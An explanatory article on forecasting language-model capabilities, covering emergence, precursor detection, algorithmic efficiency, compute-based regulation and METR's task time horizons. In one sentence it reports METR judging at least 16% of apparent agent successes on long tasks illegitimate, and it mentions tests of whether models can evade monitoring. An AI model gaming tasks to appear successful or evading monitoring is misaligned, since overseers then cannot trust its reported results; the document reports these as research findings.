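Wu and Lo think hard questions contain a trap that models start to fall into as they improve, before they get good enough to avoid it. For example, one MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" and to, and small models tended to prefer an option that would be right without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo point to double descent to explain the dip on easy questions. This is a known effect in which a network's errors fall, rise and fall again as it grows.

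Part of the pattern could also come from how the questions were sorted. If weak models are mostly guessing, the questions they happen to get right go into the easy group and the ones they get wrong go into the hard group. Models that guess differently will then do worse on the easy group and better on the hard group without having learned anything. The easiest group includes a question about what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which does not seem easy.

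Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the point where accuracy takes off:

1. Split the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial in log compute to performance on the easy group, and a second-degree one to the hard group.
3. Extend both curves to larger models and take the average, on the assumption that overall performance lies between them.
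4. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same weak models.

On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a sharp rise, while an ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models did not. On an arithmetic test, the sigmoid did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. On a test of analogies, the sigmoid gave a flat line, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise but somewhat overestimated it. Wu and Lo judge the forecasts from plots and give no average error.

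Wu and Lo chose the cut-off by hand after seeing where accuracy began to rise sharply. A forecaster would not have known that point, so their predictions were not forecasts in the strict sense.

The forecast also depends on the degree of the polynomial. A second-degree curve that falls and then starts to flatten must eventually rise, so the predicted recovery is partly built into the method. Higher-degree curves for the hard group forecast badly, as did a seventh-degree curve for the easy group. On MMLU, the fifth-degree version also failed when Wu and Lo lowered the cut-off from about 3 × 10²² to 2 × 10²² FLOP. The method's main advantage is that it requires only tests of existing models, with no training.

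### Watching the network for a precursor

Some abilities depend on a part of the network that forms before they appear. The best-understood case is induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the model sees "A" again, it predicts "B". One attention head first has to link each token to the one before it. A second head, the induction head, can then find the earlier "A" and copy what followed it.

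Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed and recorded when the previous-token head formed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The runs acquired induction in almost the same order as they formed the head (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the run. Baherwani and colleagues had found that the timing of such abilities varies with the seed, and in Howe's experiment the timing of the head could be used to predict which runs would acquire induction early.

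A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened. A high correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a method can forecast.

Howe registered the rules before each test. Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, because their text contained no repetition or they had only one layer, and none of them triggered a false alarm. With the rule unchanged, the predicted 300-step range contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language.

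The rule failed two further tests. In the first, which used a language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the head formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, so all ten gave false alarms. Also requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour eliminated these false alarms. In the second, halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the precursor and induction. Howe then replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, which puts induction at about 1.19 times the step that triggers the alarm. Induction fell within the range based on this ratio in all five new runs. The registration was in Howe's own public repository, not with a third party.

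Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tried a similar method on public models. With constants fitted to five Pythia models, the forecasts for six others had a median error of 5%. Forecasts based on randomly chosen heads were no better than guessing. But Howe found that induction appeared after about the same number of tokens in all five Pythia models examined, so a forecaster could do well on that family by predicting the same token count every time. Dong's result on OLMo-1B is better evidence because that model comes from a different developer. Its constant was 1.244, compared with 1.241 for the Pythia models.

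Sometimes the training settings alone can help predict when an ability will appear. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for when induction heads formed in 35 models. The timing depended on how much text the model processed per step and how long each passage was, but not on model size. Such a formula predicts the same timing for every random seed, whereas measuring a precursor can reveal differences between seeds. Both approaches rely on years of research into induction, and for most abilities nobody knows what the precursor would be.

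### Lead time, cost and coverage

| Method | Lead in compute | Main cost | Abilities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling until success | about 2.5 times | up to 100,000 attempts per problem | answers that a program can check and a model cannot easily guess |
| Finetuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times | dozens of finetuning runs | tasks with training examples |
| Splitting by difficulty | no figure reported | testing existing models | multiple-choice tests |
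| Watching a precursor | about 1.2 times, within one run | frequent measurements and repeated small runs | abilities with a known precursor |

These forecasts span small increases in compute compared with the increases developers make between model generations. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used about 45 times the compute of its largest Llama 2 model. Snell and colleagues forecast across a fourfold increase. They contrast this with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which spanned a thousandfold increase but covered problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

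A precursor gives less warning than the other methods, but it appears during the training run, when a developer can still act on it. If an ability appeared on day 100 of a run at constant speed, a precursor 84% of the way there would leave 16 days to prepare tests or pause the run. The other methods could inform the decision to start the run. Sampling and splitting also complement each other, because sampling fails on multiple-choice questions and researchers have tried splitting only on those.

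### Abilities nobody has thought to test

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that loss thresholds for classes of ability, such as strategic planning, could turn "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns". Somebody would still have to define the classes and write tests for them. All four methods are limited to abilities that somebody has already imagined, because each requires problems with checkable answers, training examples, a list of questions or a known precursor.

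For abilities that people can name, registered forecasts would again be the most convincing test at the frontier. They would need to cover several dozen abilities on which a developer's current models score zero or no better than chance. Some of these abilities would have to be unlikely to appear in the next model, because otherwise a forecaster who predicts that everything will appear could look accurate. Small models trained without the relevant text, like Howe's, would help measure false alarms beforehand.

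An outside body would hold the forecasts while the developer trained a model with at least ten times the compute. Each forecast would give a probability that the ability appears and a range of compute in which its score first passes a set level. The developer would save copies of the model often during training to show when the score passed that level. The outside body would score the forecasts on accuracy, warning time and false alarms, and compare them with simple rules, such as predicting no change or using a loss threshold fixed in advance. The model would also have to be tested after reinforcement learning, which could bring out abilities that training on text alone did not.

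Outside testers could meanwhile search the finished model for abilities missing from the list. Their count would be incomplete, but it would give a minimum for how many abilities the forecasts had left out.

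## Whether a given amount of compute keeps buying the same ability

Even a curve that fits perfectly describes only one way of training. As developers improve their training text and methods, models reach the same score with less compute, so the whole S-curve moves to the left on a plot of score against training compute.

If new methods make training g times as efficient, a model trained with C operations performs like an older one trained with g × C, its effective compute. The logistic formula becomes

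p = 1 / (1 + (M/(g × C))^k)

so the midpoint drops from M to M/g, while the slope and ceiling stay the same. A developer who trains the large model with the same methods as the small ones can ignore g. Anyone who wants to know how much compute an ability will take in two years has to estimate it.

### How fast the threshold falls

LLaMA-13B, which Meta released in 2023, is an early example of a model reaching similar ability with less compute. Training its 13 billion parameters on a trillion tokens took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. It scored 46.9% on MMLU, while GPT-3 had scored 43.9% in 2020, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored at chance on the same test.

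Much of this saving came from a better balance between parameters and training tokens, not from better text. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 gives nearly the same loss for GPT-3 (about 2.00) and LLaMA-13B (about 2.02), because OpenAI had given GPT-3 too many parameters for its 300 billion tokens. Developers could correct that imbalance only once, so later gains had to come from other improvements.

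Ho and colleagues estimate that models need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same ability. If an ability takes C₀ operations now, then after t years it takes

C₀ / 6^t

An ability that needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need 1.7 × 10²³ a year later and 2.8 × 10²² after two years. At this rate, the threshold falls tenfold in about 15 months. Forecasters can extrapolate single test scores with much confidence only up to about ten times the compute, so within 15 months an old curve can be off by the entire range over which it was useful.

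Other methods give slower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. They combined open training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with open text collections from the same years, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters for an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

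| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han) | 5.3 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 8.0 × 10²² |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |

Part of the gap probably comes from what the two teams measured. Ho and colleagues used test scores of finished models, so gains from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning count as efficiency. Patel and Han looked only at published methods for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They also point out that better network designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured on small models.

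Some methods also help large models more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for a network design that is 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the gain grows steadily in between, effective compute rises as the 1.11th power of actual compute. The S-curve then moves left and gets steeper, with k rising from 1 to 1.11. Fitting a new curve to small models that use the new design would capture the steepening, which shifting the old curve by a fixed factor would miss.

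### Compute and loss in late 2026

By the end of 2026, a model's training compute had become a poor guide to its ability. In December, Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and he attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). That is less than about 2.6 times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Kaplan also thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

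LessWrong user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that the word "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable series, took more.

Cheaper training runs do not mean that developers need less compute overall. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also spend it on experiments and on generating training data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

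software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, ten times the research compute with the same amount of labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Thresholds therefore fall partly because developers use compute for research, and progress could slow if they could no longer run as many experiments.

Loss has also departed from its old trend. Cotra and Denain, at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses that Pachocki published for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast. METR's range for the increase is four to ten times. If the power law had stayed the same and compute had grown by the same factor every year, loss would have fallen by slightly less each year.

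Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell from 0.902 to 0.761. At the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured on ordinary text in 2020, that drop would take about 30 times the compute, though the rate on OpenAI's code may be different. OpenAI has not published its compute figures. It could have used 30 times the compute with unchanged methods, or 5 times the compute with methods six times as efficient.

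The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it succeeded, two years of research and unused computing capacity took effect within months. If so, the steep stretch reflects one company catching up and should not continue at the same rate.

Anthropic's figures give this some support. 机器之心 reports that the company's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, which is 2.4 times as fast. That is a much smaller change than OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because the 2026 rate covers only seven months and depends on an unreleased model. Mowshowitz also mentions doubts about OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and the chart may not correct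 for a change in how the company divides text into tokens.

### Training after pretraining, and reasoning

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The table shows several models' pretraining losses and their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability, as 机器之心 reports them. Each company measures loss on its own text, so losses are comparable only within a company.

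| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Ability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a rough minimum for what a model can do but no maximum (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

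Among Anthropic's models from the second half of 2026, those with lower loss still mostly scored higher. One exception is an internal model from August, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

Plots against training compute also leave out the compute a model uses to reason before it answers. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 4 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 200-token answer, and 4 × 10¹⁵ if it writes 20,000 tokens of working. The training compute is the same in both cases, but the model may score far higher on a mathematics test with the working. A forecaster therefore has to fix the amount of reasoning before giving the model a single score on the plot.

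Models also differ in how much they gain from writing more. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers suggest this may be why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while indexes of ability did not. METR calls this a hypothesis and says its note received less review than its usual reports.

Epoch AI notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, answer-time compute and written reasoning over the same few months, so the effect of each is hard to isolate. The benefits also seem to vary between tasks. On WeirdML V2, where models get no tools and only five attempts to submit working code, Epoch AI found no sign of the faster progress it saw on other measures, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

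### Replacing compute on the horizontal axis

In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which infer ability from the test scores of public models. They convert the scores to log-odds and apply principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. If models that do well on exam questions also tend to do well on trivia and common sense, one number describes most of their performance. A second number might describe how unusually good or bad a model is at programming.

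Fogelson and colleagues report that the main component correlates with the logarithm of compute. Within one family of models, the relation is roughly

ability = a + b × log C

where a and b differ between families. A family trained on better text may have a higher a, so it reaches the same ability with less compute. To forecast a new test, a researcher plots scores on it against ability instead of compute, and models from different developers can then share a curve. The researcher trains nothing and has far more data points than a single family could provide. However, forecasting a future model's score also requires predicting its ability, which brings back the question of how methods will change.

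Forecasters can use release dates to account for changes in how much ability a given amount of compute produces. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods. Some predicted a test score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted the main component or an Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of answers. Apollo Research, which took part in the study, explains that the published forecasts use release date to predict Elo rating, and then Elo rating to predict test score, without using compute. The date stands in for both compute and methods, so the forecast relies on their combined progress continuing at its past pace. The team also made separate forecasts for agents with and without optimised tools and prompts, because a developer can use these to raise a score without retraining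 the model.

*Prescriptive Scaling* (February 2026) estimates the best attainable score at each level of compute, rather than the typical score, and checks whether that boundary moves as newer models come out. Suppose three models trained with 10²³ FLOP score 40%, 55% and 62%. A developer deciding what to spend cares most about the 62%, since the other two models may simply have been trained less well. If the best score at 10²³ FLOP reached 75% a year later, the boundary would have risen by 13 points. The comparison has to account for the number of models, because the best of 500 will usually beat the best of 50 even if methods have not improved.

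### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the public implementation of Ho and colleagues' method. It gives each model an ability A, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. Leaving guessing aside, a logistic curve connects them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. In an invented example, an easy benchmark has D = 130 and s = 0.1, and a hard one has D = 150 and s = 0.2.

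| Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 88% |

If one model was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 73%, its ability is 140, and the formula predicts a score of 12% on the hard one. If another model was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, its ability is 150. The two models can then be compared on one scale, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. This works only if enough other models were tested on both benchmarks, because their scores determine how much harder one is than the other. Ho and colleagues combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in this way.

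The estimates are least precise when a model scores near 0% or 100% on a benchmark. On the easy benchmark, an increase from 95% to 97% raises the estimated ability by more than five points, while an increase from 50% to 52% raises it by less than one. Even a well-tested model's estimate is noticeably uncertain. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, which corresponds to scores between 58% and 84% on the invented hard benchmark.

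The index also shows how one can get from scores to a yearly gain in efficiency. In simplified form, with t in years,

ability = a + b × log₁₀ C + c × t

where c is the yearly gain at constant compute. A year of better methods is then worth c/b tenfold increases in compute. A sixfold gain means that c/b is 0.78.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies a model's ability, and that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it elsewhere. Different versions of the index can also disagree. Anthropic's version, which produced the ability scores given earlier, uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. These have few links to the public data, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

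### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Critics object that nobody knows whether equal steps on such a scale are equal gains in ability. Going from 130 to 140 may not be as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160. The spacing of the index comes from the choice of a logistic curve, not from a physical quantity like the one a thermometer measures.

The algebra bears this out. Define a = e^(A/10) and d = e^(D/10). The formula then becomes

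score = a^(10s) / (a^(10s) + d^(10s))

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But models that gain ten points a year on the old scale multiply their ability by 2.7 each year on the new one. The data fit both versions equally well, so they cannot show whether ability is growing steadily or exponentially.

For many purposes, the choice of scale does not matter. Test score forecasts and model rankings are the same on either scale. A developer can also measure how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one's scores without knowing how far apart two levels of ability are. An average over many different models, like Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure, is less secure because it relies on an assumed relation between ability and compute. Claims about whether progress is speeding up depend directly on how far apart the scale places levels of ability.

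Fogelson and colleagues argue that the choice of scale should depend on what people need from a model. Suppose a cheap model gets 20% of tasks wrong and an expensive one 10%, and that later models get 2% and 1% wrong. The gap in accuracy shrinks from ten points to one, but the expensive model still makes half as many errors. An engineer who checks the model's work every few hours may stop noticing the difference, but one who wants to hand over ever longer tasks will still notice it, because a long task gives errors more chances to occur. Both scales measure something real, and no experiment on the models could show which is right.

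### Rules with a fixed compute figure

Some laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP, 机器之心 reports. According to Anthropic, most Claude models of 2026 fall below that threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a rule meant to cover whatever ability took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would need a threshold of 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would offset about 15 months of progress at that rate.

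As backslashN points out, a falling threshold also weakens international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters become sufficient. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods need a third as much, so matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

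Pachocki has proposed limits based on loss, which would take better pretraining methods into account. Kaplan objects that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and that it could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of ability measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. An index of ability is also harder to manipulate than loss. A developer can make loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, but it would have to weaken its product or misreport the results to make the index look worse.

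## Whether smooth gains cause sudden changes in practical use

A jump in test scores that comes only from pass-or-fail scoring may still matter, because much real work is pass or fail too. A program that crashes on its first line is useless however good the rest of it is, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. For such work, exact-match scores reflect users' experience better than token probabilities do, so a sudden rise in those scores means a sudden rise in usefulness.

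On the other hand, people often don't need a perfect result. A programmer can fix one bug in an otherwise sound program, and an editor can correct a draft. Automatic tests can catch a failure so that the agent can try again. In these cases a nearly right answer is still useful, so usefulness grows gradually as answers improve.

A gradual gain in an agent's value can still change behaviour abruptly. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, while writing the request for an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the agent fails, the person has to do the job anyway. With a success rate of p, delegating saves an average of 60p − 15 minutes, so it saves time only if p is above 25%. The average saving grows steadily with p, but someone who delegates whenever it saves time on average will switch from never delegating this job to always delegating it when p passes 25%. If the check misses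 every failure, and each failure takes ten hours to fix later, the break-even point is 92.5%.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

An agent that gets each of n steps right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the whole task with probability pⁿ, just as with exact match on long answers. The length it completes half the time is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
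|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability per step is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it cuts errors tenfold and makes those tasks ten times as long. For a user whose task always takes 1,000 steps, the success rate would be 0.004% at 99% reliability, 37% at 99.9% and 90% at 99.99%.

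The success rate on a long job can seem to jump suddenly, but it can rise only as fast as the error rate per step falls. Raising it from 20% to 80% takes a 7.2-fold cut in the error rate per step, however long the job is. If that error rate halves every seven months, the rise takes about 20 months.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long models stay accurate on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

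In another test, reasoning models received all the words at once, and the researchers measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, these lengths correspond to reliabilities of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step. A test of single steps would barely distinguish these models, although one could handle lists 18 times as long as another. Adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, where an agent has many possible actions. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

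Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used minutes of human working time instead. Ord's model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task:

success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the task length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model also predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long.

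Ord compared the model with data from METR, which had measured agents and human experts on the same 170 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, succeeded half the time on tasks that took human experts 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks that took them 15 minutes. The second length is about a quarter of the first, while the model predicts a third, but the difference was within the margin of error. If task lengths kept doubling every seven months, as METR had found, agents would reach 99% reliability at a given length about four years after reaching 50%. If that is right, users who need very high reliability would get years of warning.

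### Errors that cluster and errors that agents repair

The steps of a task are not independent in practice. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into a model's record of earlier turns and found that the more they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) asked two open reasoning models for twice as many steps, and their accuracy fell even on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. Doubling a task's length can therefore reduce the success rate to less than its square, the rate expected if steps were independent.

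In METR's data, however, success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord changed position in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted by Ruiqi Zhao). Zhao objects that the data cannot show this, because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might have a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. On an equal mix, it would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. A constant failure rate across all tasks would give 50%, 25% and 6%. The failure rate therefore seems to decline, even though it is constant within each task. Ord's 2025 paper mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

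There is good evidence that failures cluster by task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Clustering makes retries less useful. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would solve 97% of tasks within five tries. If only attempts on the mixed third had that chance, and the other tasks always succeeded or always failed, five tries would solve only about 66%. But a user who knows which tasks fall in the reliable third can already delegate those, even though the average success rate is only 50%.

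Agents can also notice mistakes and repair them. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, its failure rate per step is

(1 − p) × (1 − r)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 69-step tasks half the time. If it also repairs nine out of ten of its errors, that length rises to 693 steps, the same gain as making one-tenth as many errors. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to check their answers did not fully stop earlier mistakes from causing new ones.

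Dividing a task into parts that someone can check also reduces how much errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time almost never completes 1,000 steps in a row without an error. But if a reliable check follows every 100 steps and the agent repeats any part that fails, each part takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole job takes about 2,700 steps. At 95% accuracy per step, each part would take about 170 attempts.

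Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests that there could be a real threshold because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. An hour of debugging is hard to divide, but a year-long software project nearly always consists of smaller pieces. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project cleanly may itself be a long task and because teams benefit when everyone understands the whole.

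### METR's time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays experts to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each agent then makes six independent attempts at every task. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success against the logarithm of human time, which is the same as

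success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the decline. The 80% horizon is the length at which the fitted curve passes through 80%, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). The horizon measures how hard a task is and not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61, and the 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours. Ord's original model would have put the 80% horizon at nearly four hours. The eightfold gap between the two horizons implies a gentle slope, with β at about 0.67. At that slope, the 50% horizon has to double six times, to 64 times its length, to raise the average success rate on tasks of one length from 20% to 80%.

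The ranges are wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models. A logistic curve's midpoint is easy to locate with many tasks on both sides of it, but when an agent solves most of the long tasks, the midpoint lies near or beyond the edge of the data, and one or two results can move it a long way. Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably. Many of the human times for long tasks were also guesses. METR marked all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

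Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

METR has since added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Even at that pace, six doublings take about 22 months, so average success on tasks of one length would rise over that period, although success on a single task could change much faster.

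The rate at which time horizons grow is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

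The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that, across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a model's ability improved steadily, its horizon would grow quickly through the first range and more slowly through the second.

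### Results from inside companies

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's own researchers gave to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

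The average covers very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed on 75% of coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. With the invented figures given earlier, delegating an hour-long job would save an average of 32 minutes at a 79% success rate and nothing at 25%. A developer could therefore hand over nearly all of one kind of work and keep the other, without any sudden change in the model.

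OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of the success charts in an earlier report, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report had needed human help.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Forecasters had used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate METR horizons for newer models. Naam finds that, at 80% success, these estimates are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google for the same models. The extrapolated horizon for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google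 (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

The choice of 80% matters a great deal. The table shows the results of drawing METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
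| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the curve | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. These estimates are rough, because an S-shaped curve always fits two points exactly and the data included no tasks under two hours. But they show that the same results can look like fast or slow progress, depending on the chosen success rate.

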